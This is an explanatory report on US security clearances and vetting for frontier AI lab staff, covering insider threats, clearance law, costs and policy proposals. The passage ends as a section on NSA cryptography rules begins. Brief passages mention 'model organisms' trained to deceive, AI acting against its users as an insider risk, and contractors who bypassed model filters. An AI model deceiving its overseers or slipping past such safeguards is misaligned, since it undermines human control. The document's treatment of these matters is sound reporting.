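# Security clearances and personnel vetting for AI lab employees: security, talent and competitiveness

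## What AI labs hold, who works there and what vetting means

Personnel vetting means checking whether a person can be trusted with access to something sensitive. Governments have long vetted the people who handle military and intelligence secrets. In the United States, officials, researchers and companies now argue over how far to extend vetting to frontier labs, the companies that train the most capable AI models, such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. The labs are private firms that recruit heavily abroad and work mostly on their own commercial products. Some people want lab employees to hold government security clearances, or foreign nationals to be kept away from the most advanced models. Others answer that the labs depend on foreign researchers and that such rules would weaken the country more than they protect it.

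The argument is hard to follow without knowing what a lab holds that thieves or foreign governments would want, and which of several procedures a speaker means by "vetting".

### What there is to steal

Most discussions of lab security start from model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Anyone who copies the files that hold them has the model. RAND, an American research organisation, called weights an AI company's "crown jewels" in a 2024 report on protecting them. A thief who runs a private copy escapes the company's limits on customers, such as filters and account bans, and can retrain the model for other purposes without doing any research.

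Few jobs require direct contact with the weights. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a draft from a non-profit task force that includes security staff from the labs, lists training a model, fine-tuning it (further training for a particular purpose), running it, and interpretability research, which studies a model's internal workings. The administrators who look after the machines probably belong on the list too. Labs can also place technical limits on the people who do this work. Anthropic's risk report of February 2026 described a rule that a second employee must approve any request for access to weights. The company also caps the rate at which data can leave sensitive systems, so that copying a file of several terabytes takes longer and is easier to notice.

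Training methods are much harder to protect. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026), by Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, also at RAND, is about these methods, which include the design of a model, the preparation of its data, the techniques that improve it after its main training, and the tricks that make it cheaper to run. Between 2012 and 2023, the computing power that a language model needed to reach a fixed level of performance halved about every eight months through better methods alone, a nearly threefold improvement each year.

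Some methods take tens of thousands of lines of code, while others fit into a few sentences that a researcher could give away at a party. They exist in code, internal documents, chat messages, slides and people's memories. A small research team can keep some of them to itself, but many are useless until engineers across the company apply them, so far more people know them than can access the weights. Methods can also leak through recorded conversations. In October 2026, prosecutors charged an OpenAI engineer with hiding a recording device in a conference room to capture talk about the company's technology, according to ABC News' *Employee arrested after listening device found in OpenAI conference room* (2026).

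The value of stolen weights and stolen methods also depends on who steals them. Weights give a thief one working model immediately, while a method is useful mainly to a company or state with enough chips, data and engineers to apply it to every model it trains afterwards. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues give the example of reinforcement learning from human feedback, the technique of training a model on people's ratings of its answers. Anyone training models who had obtained it before its publication could have made each later model more useful, but a criminal gang could have done little with it except sell it. A vetting scheme that covers only the handful of people who handle weights leaves out most of the people who know the methods.

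Labs also hold models that the public cannot use. In August 2026 Anthropic disclosed that it had an internal model, apparently more powerful than its top model Mythos, that it did not plan to release, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). Greater capability is only one reason for keeping a model inside. *Closing the AI Security Gap*, a 2026 essay on lab security, lists several others:

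- models built for internal chores, such as AI research or watching other models for signs of misbehaviour;
- "helpful-only" versions, which lack the training that makes a model refuse dangerous requests and which staff use in safety tests;
- "model organisms", which researchers deliberately train to deceive or misbehave in order to study the behaviour;
- versions with extra training on, for instance, biological data, which show how much harm a model could do in the wrong hands.

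A person can misuse such a model without copying it if they have permission to query it, which researchers, engineers and safety testers need for their daily work. Some outsiders also have this permission, including contractors whom labs pay to rate and label model answers. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that in April 2026 a tip led Anthropic to discover that a few contractors at labelling firms had exploited a flaw to get a credential for querying models outside their assigned work. One of these models was Mythos Preview, which Anthropic was then releasing only to a limited group. The contractors could query it for roughly two weeks without the filters that block dangerous biology. Nobody took weights or customer data, and Anthropic contained the problem within 90 minutes of learning of it. A vetting rule written for "employees"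 would not have applied to these contractors.

The last asset, and the smallest in volume, is the record of tests for dangerous capabilities. Before releasing a model, labs test whether it can help someone build chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, or break into computer systems. If the model does well, the record contains the dangerous answers. Export law already controls some technical information of this kind, and Just Security's July 2026 article *Vetting Foreign AI Talent* points out that such a test could release controlled information to whoever runs it. The people with access are the specialists who design and run the tests and the colleagues who read the results.

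### Who counts as an insider

An insider is a person with authorised access who could misuse it, knowingly or not. The standard American definition, quoted in *Misaligned AI as a new insider risk* by Apollo Research, a company that tests AI models, covers harm done "wittingly or unwittingly". An engineer who sells a training recipe is an insider threat, and so is one who describes it to a friendly stranger at a conference. The *Issue Brief* from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body to which several labs belong, also names both negligence and malice. Background checks look mainly for signs of malice. Apollo Research extends the term to AI systems that act against their users' wishes, a problem that background checks on employees cannot address.

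Insiders worry security planners because of the access they start with. RAND's report on model weights groups them with large cybercrime syndicates, and *Sella Nevo on who's trying to steal frontier AI models*, a 2024 80,000 Hours interview with the report's lead author, explains why. A researcher who decides to steal a model may know less about hacking and have less money than a criminal group, but starts with far more access. Both can be expected to get past the first line of defence, and many of the same measures work against both.

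Anthropic was unusually frank about the limits of such measures in its February 2026 report. It designed its protection for weights to stop most attackers who do not work for a state, along with "unsophisticated" insiders, but not "sophisticated" ones. It defines a sophisticated insider as anyone who has lasting access to the systems that process weights, or who can request temporary access, which includes the employees who work most closely with the weights. Anthropic added that defending against them would take more investment in security than it had so far achieved. A company that cannot fully stop a trusted employee from stealing weights has good reason to vet the people it trusts, but this does not show how often such employees steal or whether a check would have caught them.

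### Four measures that go by the name of vetting

An employer's background check is the most familiar of the four. The company makes the decision using whatever evidence it can lawfully collect about a candidate's record, and nobody is excluded automatically. It cannot look into intelligence files, and Thiergart and colleagues regard the check as inherently limited even with a detailed questionnaire modelled on the government's own. Most frontier labs have their headquarters in California, where an employer that commissions an investigative report on a candidate from an outside firm must disclose the nature and scope of the inquiry, get written permission and let the candidate ask for a copy. Tom Lyons of the 2430 Group, an organisation that works against economic espionage, told the Senate Judiciary Committee that such requirements can keep companies from checking for foreign influence at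 all, because no company wants to give a counterintelligence assessment to its subject.

Government-assisted vetting is meant to fill that gap. Public agencies would help a company assess its people, using information the company cannot see, and the company would still decide whom to hire and what to show them. No one would be excluded automatically, and a foreign citizen could pass. The White House gave the idea an official basis in early June 2026 with National Security Presidential Memorandum 11, which directed the Pentagon, the Department of Energy and the intelligence agencies to form partnerships with willing AI companies and listed help with personnel vetting as one possible form. A proposal in Just Security for carrying out the memorandum would have the agencies keep the sensitive findings to themselves and send the lab only a recommendation. Much would depend on details such as whether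 a lab could in practice ignore a negative recommendation.

A security clearance is a US government agency's finding that a person is eligible for access to classified information. The agency decides after an investigation, considering factors such as foreign ties and money troubles. Only US citizens are eligible for a clearance, although in rare cases the government can grant a non-citizen limited access without one.

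A security clearance governs access to classified information, but most of what an AI lab holds, including its weights and training methods, is ordinarily company property that no agency has classified. Requiring lab staff to hold clearances would therefore use the government's test of trustworthiness for something other than its original purpose. Claude Gov, a version of Anthropic's model for national security work, runs on the government's secret and top secret cloud networks, and every user must hold at least a Secret clearance. Users need the clearance because of the classified network and the information on it. In February 2026, the strongest model underlying Claude Gov was Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic was also selling to the general public.

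A bar based on nationality involves no judgement of the individual. The government, or a company acting on its orders, excludes everyone in a legal category except those for whom officials grant a licence. On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to give any foreign person access to two of its models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, even inside the United States. Export law can treat sharing controlled technology with a foreigner there as an export. Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality, so it suspended both models for everybody. Its own foreign employees lost access without any individual check. The department lifted the controls on 30 June.

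### US persons, foreign persons and the foreign-born

In US export law, a "US person" is a citizen, a permanent resident (green card holder), or someone to whom the United States has granted refugee status or asylum. Any other individual, such as a researcher on a work visa, is a "foreign person". "Foreign national" usually means anyone without US citizenship, so a permanent resident from France is both a foreign national and a US person. Export rules treat that person like a citizen, but a security clearance requires actual citizenship.

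| | Citizen, wherever born | Permanent resident, refugee or person with asylum | Researcher on a work visa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employer's background check | Can pass | Can pass | Can pass |
| Government-assisted vetting | Can pass | Can pass | Can pass |
| Security clearance | Can qualify | Excluded | Excluded |
| Export-law bar on foreign persons | Unaffected | Unaffected | Excluded without a licence |

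Loose wording causes the most problems in the middle column. A politician who promises to keep "foreign nationals" away from advanced models would exclude people whom the June 2026 order did not affect. A requirement that all staff hold clearances would also exclude them, without mentioning nationality.

"Foreign-born" describes where a person was born, not their current citizenship. Many foreign-born employees of American labs are US citizens, so they can apply for a clearance and a bar on foreign persons does not apply to them. Published statistics seldom separate them from noncitizens. Just Security cites a widely repeated estimate from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a think tank at Georgetown University, that roughly 70 percent of leading AI researchers in the United States were "foreign-born or foreign-educated" as of July 2023. That total can include naturalised citizens,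 and even Americans by birth who took a degree abroad. The estimate is evidence that American AI draws on talent from abroad, but it does not show how many people a given rule would exclude.

Would clearances, closer vetting or a ban on foreigners protect what the labs hold? Would the United States lose the people who build its AI as a result?

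## How a US security clearance works and what it would take to clear a whole lab

An AI lab cannot apply for security clearances for its staff on its own initiative. An agency must first want to share classified information with the company, and the company must then show that a particular employee needs to see it. Clearing an entire workforce would reverse this order, because the lab would start with a list of employees and then look for classified information they need.

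### Clearing the company

Before any of its employees may see classified information, a company needs a facility clearance, which is the government's finding that the company itself is eligible for access. Under the industrial security rule in the Code of Federal Regulations, a company cannot request its own clearance. It needs a sponsor, either a government agency or another company that already has a clearance, and the sponsor must have work for it that requires classified information.

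To pass the review, the company must also exist under US law, operate in the United States and have a record of honest dealing. An office abroad, such as Google DeepMind's headquarters in London, could not qualify. The most senior manager, the head of the security programme and the official responsible for insider threats all need personal clearances. The government can require other executives to hold them too.

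Reviewers also examine foreign ownership, control or influence. Under the eCFR's *Foreign ownership, control, or influence (FOCI)*, a company is under such influence when a foreign interest has the power to direct the company's affairs in a way that could expose classified information or harm its work on a contract. Foreign investment alone does not disqualify a company. In OpenAI's case, reviewers would look at whether SoftBank of Japan, a large investor, could steer the company's decisions. A company under foreign influence can often still qualify by signing an agreement that limits the foreign owner's role.

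The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA), the part of the Pentagon that does most of this work, publishes no processing time for facility clearances, according to *Getting a Facility Clearance*, a post by Jones on a job board's blog. Jones writes that the agency receives roughly 1,500 to 1,700 applications a year and returns 67 percent of them as incomplete.

### Clearing the person

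Once the company is eligible, it can put forward only employees for whom access to classified information is essential to their tasks under a classified contract. The level of clearance they need depends on how the information is classified. Officials mark information Secret if its disclosure could be expected to cause serious damage to national security, and Top Secret if the damage could be "exceptionally grave". Some intelligence is held in compartments that require approval in addition to a Top Secret clearance.

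The Department of Energy has its own clearances for nuclear secrets, formally called "access authorizations". Its Q clearance requires the same depth of investigation as Top Secret and allows access to the most sensitive information on nuclear weapons, while its L clearance covers less sensitive material.

The employee fills in Standard Form 86 (SF-86), a long questionnaire about past homes and jobs, relatives, foreign contacts and travel, debts, drug use and criminal record. The government has begun to replace it with a simpler form. Agencies are to use the new form for all vetting by September 2027, according to the *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report* (2026) from the Performance Accountability Council, the senior officials who oversee vetting reform. Agencies collected just over 300 of the new forms between April and June 2026, so a lab employee who applied today would almost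 certainly still complete the SF-86.

Investigators check the answers. For a Secret clearance, they rely mainly on records, such as credit files, police databases and fingerprints, and interview the applicant only if needed. For a Top Secret clearance, they always interview the applicant and also talk to neighbours, colleagues and others who know them. This fieldwork explains most of the difference in price between the two.

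An adjudicator, a trained official who did not carry out the investigation, then makes the decision under Security Executive Agent Directive 4 (SEAD 4). The directive has 13 guidelines:

- allegiance to the United States, foreign influence and foreign preference;
- sexual behaviour, personal conduct and criminal conduct;
- financial considerations;
- alcohol consumption, drug involvement and psychological conditions;
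- handling of protected information, outside activities and use of information technology.

Each guideline lists facts that raise a concern and facts that reduce it. A large debt counts against an applicant, for example, but less so if it came from a medical emergency and the person is paying it off. The adjudicator weighs the whole record instead of adding up points. *Executive Order 12968* (1995), which still sets the basic rules, requires officials to resolve any doubt "in favor of the national security". A company doing its own background check has no such rule, and may decide that a brilliant engineer with an unexplained gap in her history is worth the risk.

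To see classified information, a person needs a favourable decision, a signed nondisclosure agreement and a need to know that particular information. Cleared employees also consent to government searches of their bank, credit and travel records until three years after their access ends.

Until recently, investigators reopened each case every few years. DCSA stopped offering these periodic reinvestigations at the end of June 2026, with a few exceptions, and now relies on continuous vetting, automated record checks that continue after approval. An arrest or a sudden debt produces an alert, and an official decides whether it needs investigation. About 984,000 contractor employees are in the programme, according to ClearanceJobs, a news site for people with clearances. Companies complained to DCSA that they had no reliable timetable for resolving alerts, and that an open alert could stop an employee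 from moving to a new contract. The checks also detect only events that leave a record, so they would miss an engineer who agrees to describe a training method to a foreign contact without leaving one.

### The citizenship rule and its narrow exception

Executive Order 12968 limits eligibility to citizens and forbids discrimination by national origin. A naturalised citizen born in China may still face harder questions than someone born in Ohio, because the guideline on foreign influence covers close relatives abroad.

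The order allows an agency to give a non-citizen with special expertise limited access for "compelling reasons". Investigators must be able to check the person's previous ten years. The person may see only information that the United States would release to their country of citizenship, which might allow access for a British researcher but in practice rules out a Chinese one.

In industry, the exception is a limited access authorization. DCSA's *Security Assurances for Personnel & Facilities* caps it at Secret and ties it to one programme or project, after which it lapses. Before applying, the employer must have an export licence or an official's written decision that the information may be disclosed to the person. It must also supply a technology control plan, which sets out who may access controlled technology and under what safeguards. The applicant then undergoes the investigation used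 for Top Secret, even though the authorization only reaches Secret. A lab could use this route for a few specialists on a government project, but it would not work for hundreds of researchers who move between projects every few months.

### Why most lab work falls outside the system

A commercial model's weights and training methods are ordinarily unclassified, so the people who work on them do not need access to classified information in the legal sense. Executive Order 12968 defines that need as one that arises in performing "a lawful and authorized governmental function", which does not include training a chatbot for paying customers.

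The order also forbids what a plan to clear a whole lab would require. Officials must keep the number of eligible people to a minimum, and requesting or approving eligibility "in excess of actual requirements is prohibited". They may not grant eligibility merely to let someone enter a controlled area or move around in it more easily. The order exempts agencies that make eligibility a condition of employment for everybody, but this exemption does not cover private companies. Officials therefore could not approve a lab's request for 5,000 clearances if the lab made it because it wanted trustworthy staff. A lab with a classified contract can clear only the people who work on that contract.

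The government could close this gap in some cases by classifying the work itself. Executive Order 13526 of 2009, which sets out what officials may classify, covers scientific and technological matters relating to national security, but only if the information is owned by the government, under its control, or produced by or for it. A model that a lab trains with its own money for its own customers does not meet that condition. A model built under a government contract could, and so could one the government had taken control of.

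Classifying a model would also mean keeping its weights on approved computers in approved buildings, and everyone who maintained those computers would need a clearance. Staff who are not US citizens would have to leave the work, apart from the few with limited access. A lab probably could not keep selling such a model to the public. Classification is more plausible for a model that a lab never intends to release, or for narrow results such as tests of whether a model can help design a nuclear weapon.

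A contract condition would be quicker to introduce. An agency that buys AI services could require certain people at the supplier to pass a government check. The existing clearance system already does this where the contract involves classified information. For everyone else, the agency would need another form of vetting, because the ban on excess clearances applies to contractors too. The condition would also cover only labs that want the government's business. Those labs could meet it by giving the work to a small, separate team, so it might never apply to the people who train the main model.

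The President could loosen the ban without Congress. The U.S. Code requires the President to set procedures for access to classified information but leaves their content largely to executive orders. A new order could let agencies investigate people who handle sensitive but unclassified AI systems. However, it could not easily force a private company to keep unapproved employees away from the company's own property, and a general requirement to do so would need a statute.

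### The nuclear precedent

Congress has written such a statute once, in the Atomic Energy Act. The act's category of "restricted data" covers information about the design of nuclear weapons, the production of special nuclear material (plutonium and enriched uranium) and the use of that material to produce energy. This information is restricted from the moment someone creates it, even if that person is a private citizen who has never dealt with the government. Lawyers call this "born secret". Applying the same principle to AI would remove the obstacle to officials classifying a lab's own weights.

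Two other features of the nuclear system fit AI rather well. First, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission can clear a company because of a licence instead of a contract. The NRC's *Processing facility clearance* sets out the procedure for classified information connected with a licence, including a review of the company's security plan and of foreign ownership. Congress could similarly require a licence to train or hold the most capable models and make vetted staff a condition of it. Second, the Energy Department's *Procedures for Determining Eligibility for Access to Classified Matter or Special Nuclear Material* (2016) covers access to nuclear material as well as to information. Model weights resemble that material in one respect, which is that someone who possesses them can misuse them without understanding them.

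Secrecy from birth is much harder to transfer to AI. Congress wrote the nuclear definition to cover a few technologies that the government had developed in secret, whereas AI research was developed by universities and companies that published it. Much of what a lab knows consists of small improvements on public work, which a rival in China or a student in Toronto may discover independently. A definition broad enough to cover valuable training methods would probably make it a crime to discuss ordinary machine learning research.

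The courts have also not settled whether the Constitution allows the government to declare privately developed ideas secret from the moment they are created. In 1979 the government won a temporary injunction to stop *The Progressive* magazine from printing an article about the hydrogen bomb, but it dropped the case after similar material appeared elsewhere, so the appeal court never ruled on the question.

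Classing information as restricted data would also trigger the citizenship rule, because Executive Order 12968 counts information protected under the Atomic Energy Act as classified. A licensing law would not have to. Congress could adopt the licence and the background check, leave the information unclassified, and write its own rule on who may pass. Calling this new kind of government vetting a clearance would mislead people about who could qualify.

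### Waiting times, backlog and fees

DCSA is responsible for 85 percent of the federal government's clearance decisions, according to its fact sheet *Personnel Vetting* (2025), so its speed would largely determine how quickly AI lab employees were cleared. Its most relevant figures, presented to an industry committee in 2026 and reported by ClearanceJobs, cover employees of private companies. For first clearances at both the Top Secret and Secret levels, the decision (adjudication) took longer than the investigation. A first Top Secret clearance took an average of 243 days: 20 to start the case, 97 to investigate and 126 to adjudicate. A first Secret clearance took 197 days: 21 to start the case, 59 to investigate and 117 to adjudicate.

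Older figures are lower partly because agencies left out the slowest tenth of cases. ClearanceJobs' *How long does it take to get a clearance* (2026) gave 227 days for Top Secret and 156 for Secret in the last quarter of 2025, with those cases excluded. The rise to 243 and 197 days therefore does not prove that processing slowed.

Investigations got faster across the whole government. The Performance Accountability Council reports that investigations for high-risk positions, the category that includes Top Secret, averaged 82 days between April and June 2026, down from 108 in the previous quarter. The target is 45 days. Those for moderate-risk positions, which include Secret, averaged 57 days, down from 61, against a target of 15.

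These numbers may be inaccurate. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, reported in *Personnel Security Clearances* (2025) that clearance data had significant reliability problems. In February 2026, GAO told Congress that agencies had missed their goals for nearly every phase of the process and that average times for first Top Secret clearances had increased between fiscal years 2022 and 2025.

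The backlog has started to grow again. DCSA cut its pending investigations from 259,000 in the summer of 2024 to 101,000 by early 2026. By the end of June the council's main report put the number at 121,000, while its *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report Supplemental Metrics* (2026) gave more than 152,000 for the same quarter without reconciling the two. The supplement attributes much of the growth to continuous vetting, where investigations that follow up an alert tripled from 9,000 to 27,000 in three months. Agencies with urgent needs also have to wait. In September 2026 the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, which helps defend American networks, had about 250 prospective hires held up for clearance, according to *CISA has roughly 250 prospective hires awaiting clearance, agency chief says* (DiMolfetta, 2026).

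DCSA hopes AI will speed up vetting. *AI is taking background checks from 'months to hours,' clearance agency says* (DiMolfetta, 2026) quotes an official who describes using AI to make "little tiny decisions" and then passing the results up to a human. The "months to hours" in the headline applies to parts of the process. In the same quarter, the average Top Secret case in industry still took eight months in total. More than half of that time went on adjudication, so faster record checks would shorten the wait only modestly unless adjudicators sped up too. DCSA's plan for fiscal years 2026 to 2028 targets this stage with software to support adjudicators and a system for sorting cases by risk.

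The fees are modest by the standards of the AI industry. Under DCSA's (2025) prices for the year from 1 October 2026, a Top Secret investigation costs $5,890, or $6,240 with adjudication for the Pentagon. A Secret investigation costs $455, or $735 with adjudication. Cases that require checks abroad cost another $990, and continuous vetting for the Pentagon costs $7.90 per person per month. DCSA bills government agencies for these fees, so taxpayers would pay for a lab's clearances unless a new law passed the cost on to the lab.

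### A lab of 5,000 people

Suppose Congress removed the legal obstacles and required every employee of a lab to hold a clearance. The lab's 5,000 staff are all in the United States, and 3,500 are citizens, 500 are permanent residents and 1,000 are on work visas. These proportions are illustrative. Nobody holds a clearance yet, and the citizens all apply on the same day and pass after the average wait. A thousand of the citizens have lived abroad and need additional international checks. The fees are those the Pentagon pays.

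The rule would immediately exclude 1,500 people, or 30 percent of the staff. An export-law bar on foreign persons would exclude only the 1,000 on work visas. For every additional ten percentage points of non-citizens in the workforce, a clearance requirement would exclude 500 more people.

How much work the lab loses depends on what the 3,500 citizens can do while they wait. If they could do none, the lab would lose 243 days of work from each, or about 2,330 person-years. Government practice suggests a smaller loss. According to the council's supplement, about 80 percent of workers under vetting start their jobs after a preliminary check, although this figure rests on reports from only about half of the agencies. Government-wide, the preliminary check averaged 24 days for high-risk positions and 11 for moderate-risk ones between April and June 2026. The milder case in the table assumes that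 80 percent of the lab's citizens return to work after those periods and the rest wait for a final decision.

| | All citizens at Secret | All citizens at Top Secret |
|---|---|---|
| Staff who cannot qualify | 1,500 | 1,500 |
| Investigation and adjudication | $2.6 million | $21.8 million |
| Checks abroad for 1,000 people | $1.0 million | $1.0 million |
| Continuous vetting, each year | $0.3 million | $0.3 million |
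| Average wait | 197 days | 243 days |
| Time lost if nobody works while waiting | 1,890 person-years | 2,330 person-years |
| Time lost if four fifths start early | 460 person-years | 650 person-years |

Lost work time would cost far more than the investigations. If a year of an employee's work costs the lab $400,000, an illustrative figure, the 2,330 years lost at Top Secret would be worth about $930 million. Even the milder case comes to $260 million, more than eleven times the fees for investigations and checks abroad.

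The milder case may be too optimistic. A preliminary check lets a person start a job but does not by itself give access to classified information, and Executive Order 12968 allows temporary access during an investigation only "in exceptional circumstances". On the other hand, a sensible law would let current employees keep working while their cases proceeded. That could bring the initial loss close to zero, but it would leave unvetted people in sensitive jobs for about eight months.

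New recruits would be harder to accommodate. A lab that hired 500 citizens a year and kept each one idle until a final Top Secret decision would lose about 330 person-years of work annually. Some candidates would take jobs elsewhere. DCSA could probably handle the cases from one such lab, since 3,500 cases would add about 3 percent to the 121,000 pending in June 2026. But if several labs applied together, they could lengthen the queue for everyone, including the military.

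Faster processing would not help non-citizens, because the rule excludes them. Unless the lab replaced these 1,500 people or found them other work, it would lose 1,500 person-years of work every year. After about 19 months, the cumulative loss would exceed the worst-case loss from citizens waiting for Top Secret clearances, and it would keep growing for as long as the rule remained in force.

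## Proposals to clear or vet AI lab employees

The best-known advocates of clearances do not want every frontier lab employee to hold one. Some want to clear everyone who works on a government-backed AI project, which would probably employ far fewer people than a whole lab. Others focus on employees in sensitive roles, or only on those who work on code-breaking. A June 2026 presidential memorandum offers labs optional help with vetting.

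| Who would be covered | What the proposals ask for | Legal force in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone on a government-backed AI project | Clearances or equally deep checks, plus constant monitoring | None; private authors recommend it |
| Staff in sensitive roles | Checks that get deeper as access increases | None, unless a contract or law adopts them |
| Staff who use AI to study code-breaking | Security clearances | Unclear; the proposal is a draft |
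| Staff of companies that want help | Government assistance with vetting | Binds agencies, but not companies |

### Everyone on a government-backed project

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the strongest published case for clearing or vetting lab employees in a 2024 series of essays, *Situational Awareness*. He thought labs might build artificial general intelligence, AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can, by about 2027. He thought superintelligence, which would far exceed human ability, could follow soon afterwards and would decide military contests between states. He therefore wanted the United States to guard the labs' secrets as closely as the blueprints of its bombers and submarines.

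Aschenbrenner's proposed measures include "extreme personnel vetting and security clearances", regular tests of employees' integrity, constant monitoring and less freedom to leave. All research staff would work in a sensitive compartmented information facility (SCIF), a sealed site for highly classified work. AI Frontiers' *Can the US Prevent AGI from Being Stolen?* describes SCIFs with thick walls, armed guards, computers with no outside connection, and phone-free zones. Aschenbrenner also wants cleared personnel at the data centres. He does not mention a lab's lawyers or sales staff.

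A later essay, *IV. The Project*, predicts that a core team of a few hundred researchers will move to a secure location between late 2026 and 2028. The labs might keep their corporate form and work for the government much as Boeing does. The essay presents this mainly as a forecast of what the government will do once it grasps the stakes, but it also argues that a government project is the only sane option.

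Aschenbrenner, who argues for clearances, estimates that China would gain as much from stealing the labs' training methods as from having a computing cluster ten or more times larger. He says that in 2024 thousands of people at the labs had access to the most important secrets, and the labs did almost no background checks. He argues that companies could fix the worst of this themselves, and points to trading firms that protect strategies an employee could give away in an hour's conversation.

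Aschenbrenner doubts that companies could stop a state that made theft its top priority. He argues that only a government has the authority to subject employees to intense vetting and threaten them with prison for leaking, and that only its agencies have long experience with foreign intelligence services. An unnamed security expert told him that China could probably still steal the weights after an all-out private effort, and that only something like a government project could reduce the chance below 10 percent. Aschenbrenner also argues that a longer lead would improve safety, because a country ahead by a year or two has time to delay a dangerous model, while one ahead by a month or two will feel pressure to take risks.

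He argues that strict security is worth the slower research that some people fear. A 10 percent slowdown might hurt one lab against its competitors, but the country would benefit if every lab accepted it. In his view, keeping 90 percent of the progress as a national advantage is better than keeping none because China steals everything immediately.

This comparison depends on how many new methods leak now and how many would still leak under strict security. Suppose a new method gives the country an advantage only while rivals do not have it, and half of all new methods leak. If strict security lowered that share to 20 percent and slowed research by 10 percent, the advantage would rise from 50 to 72 percent of what the labs could discover at full speed. If only a tenth leaked to begin with, the same slowdown would cancel out the benefit of even perfect security. These percentages are illustrative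 and ignore what rivals discover for themselves.

The size of the slowdown matters just as much. Aschenbrenner's 10 percent covers the slowdown from working securely, but not the loss of researchers whom a clearance rule would exclude. If their departure brought the total slowdown to 40 percent, the advantage in the first example would fall to 48 percent, slightly less than with no new security. His argument is therefore much stronger for deep vetting that foreign researchers can pass than for clearances limited to citizens.

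He also argues that the government will eventually demand a crackdown anyway, and that gradual preparation would disrupt research less than a sudden one. Clearance waiting times support the case for gradual preparation, since a lab that began clearing a few people early could avoid leaving hundreds idle for eight months during a crisis.

In April 2025, Gladstone AI, a company that studies the security risks of advanced AI, published a more detailed plan, *America's Superintelligence Project* (Harris and Harris, 2025). It draws on interviews with more than 100 specialists, including lab researchers, intelligence professionals and former special forces operators. Most of the energy, defence and national security specialists consulted did not trust the government to run a superintelligence project day to day. Harris and Harris therefore propose a partnership in which the labs do the technical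 work, the government supervises security, and everyone on the project must be cleared.

Their reason is that Chinese intelligence pressures people through relatives, money and other ties in China. According to their sources, the pressure can start with a relative's career or medical care and escalate to imprisonment, and it can reach American citizens of Chinese origin as well as Chinese nationals. Vetting would include questions about where a person's family lives and where the person has travelled, and investigators would check the answers against other evidence. The project would then monitor employees' communications and could require them to hand over their personal phones and laptops for review.

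Harris and Harris are prominent supporters of "clearing" AI researchers, but they do not want to use the government's ordinary clearance process. National security professionals told them that it takes too long and ignores useful evidence, such as data from the dark web, foreign-language sources and the advertising identifiers that track phones. They would instead rely partly on private background-check firms, whose results the government would certify and link to access. For data-centre contractors, they accept an equivalent check in place of a clearance.

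They also want to keep foreign researchers. A senior researcher at one lab told them that well over half of frontier lab researchers were foreign-born and that many were Chinese nationals. They propose aggressively expanding limited access authorizations, the existing exception for non-citizens. But issuing more authorizations would not help a Chinese researcher unless the President also dropped the condition that non-citizens may see only what the United States would release to their own country.

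Harris and Harris want an executive order to let labs hire and dismiss people on the basis of these checks without fear of wrongful termination lawsuits. An order might not achieve this, because much employment law is state law, which a President cannot simply set aside. The published plan redacts part of its discussion of what to do with researchers who fail the checks.

The plan acknowledges that strict measures would probably slow development, that some of the most capable people may be compromised, and that falling behind through excessive security would be as bad as falling behind through theft. Its central factual claim, that China has almost certainly penetrated every American frontier lab, is hard to assess because it depends heavily on the judgement of unnamed former officials and lab insiders, which outsiders cannot check.

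A national project also has some official support. In 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, called for a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire artificial general intelligence, according to *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025). The paper notes that experts disagree about how likely such a project is. The commission's recommendation is not binding, and clearances for AI researchers would become a practical question only if Congress or the President acted on it.

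### People in sensitive roles

Aschenbrenner thinks that thousands of people may have access to important secrets, but that only dozens at a given lab need the key details of any one breakthrough. His figures suggest that a lab could restrict each method to the people who need it, vet and monitor them closely, and apply lighter checks to everyone else.

RAND applied similar reasoning to model weights in 2024. Most tasks that use the weights do not require an employee to read the whole file, so a lab can make people work through interfaces that resist copying. Each such restriction reduces the number of employees the lab has to trust completely.

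RAND addressed its 2024 advice to AI companies and left government action outside its scope, so it did not call for government clearances. The report relied mostly on expert judgement. RAND interviewed 32 people, including 14 senior staff at frontier AI companies and only two specialists in insider threats.

The July 2026 successor, which covers training methods, links personnel checks to the type of attacker a company wants to stop. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues define five security levels, each for a different class of attacker. At level 3, a company sorts its information by sensitivity and runs an insider-threat programme to spot and handle employees who might misuse their access. Levels 4 and 5 include "government-standard personnel vetting", isolated facilities and limits on researchers' travel and communication.

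These levels describe what a company would probably need to protect a particular method from a particular attacker. They do not require labs to vet anyone, and each company chooses what to protect and from whom. It could, for example, choose level 4 for its weights and level 2 for its methods. On RAND's scale, a lab would need government-standard vetting to stop China's intelligence services, but probably not to meet Anthropic's aim of stopping most non-state attackers.

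"Government-standard" checks could also include foreign staff. The phrase describes how thorough a check is, so a lab could apply the same standard to a French engineer without adopting the rule that only citizens may hold clearances. Investigators might have difficulty verifying that engineer's past, and the company might need help from both governments.

The experts whom Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consulted thought that attackers at every level of capability could feasibly exploit people and weak internal procedures. Even a lab with modest security goals therefore has reason to pay attention to its staff. However, a background check would not identify most of the employees who talk too freely. RAND's main remedy is compartmentalisation, or dividing information so that few people know a complete method. Vetting helps a lab decide whom to admit to each compartment.

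The top two levels are much more burdensome than the lower ones, because protecting what employees know requires restricting their daily work. Some measures may be impossible without government help. RAND advises companies that might one day need this protection to start planning their personnel programmes now, since full implementation could take years.

Just Security and the draft SL5 standard also recommend deeper checks for people with more dangerous access, but neither makes a clearance a general requirement for working at a lab. All of these documents are voluntary, though a government contract, an insurer or a law could require labs to follow them.

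### People who use AI to study code-breaking

The most concrete proposal for security clearances came to light in December 2026 and covers only cryptography, the study of codes that protect information, including the encryption used in banking and private messages. The National Security Agency (NSA), which breaks foreign codes and intercepts communications for the US government, is considering rules for AI companies' cryptography research, according to a Reuters report of 6 December carried in Geo News' *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026).

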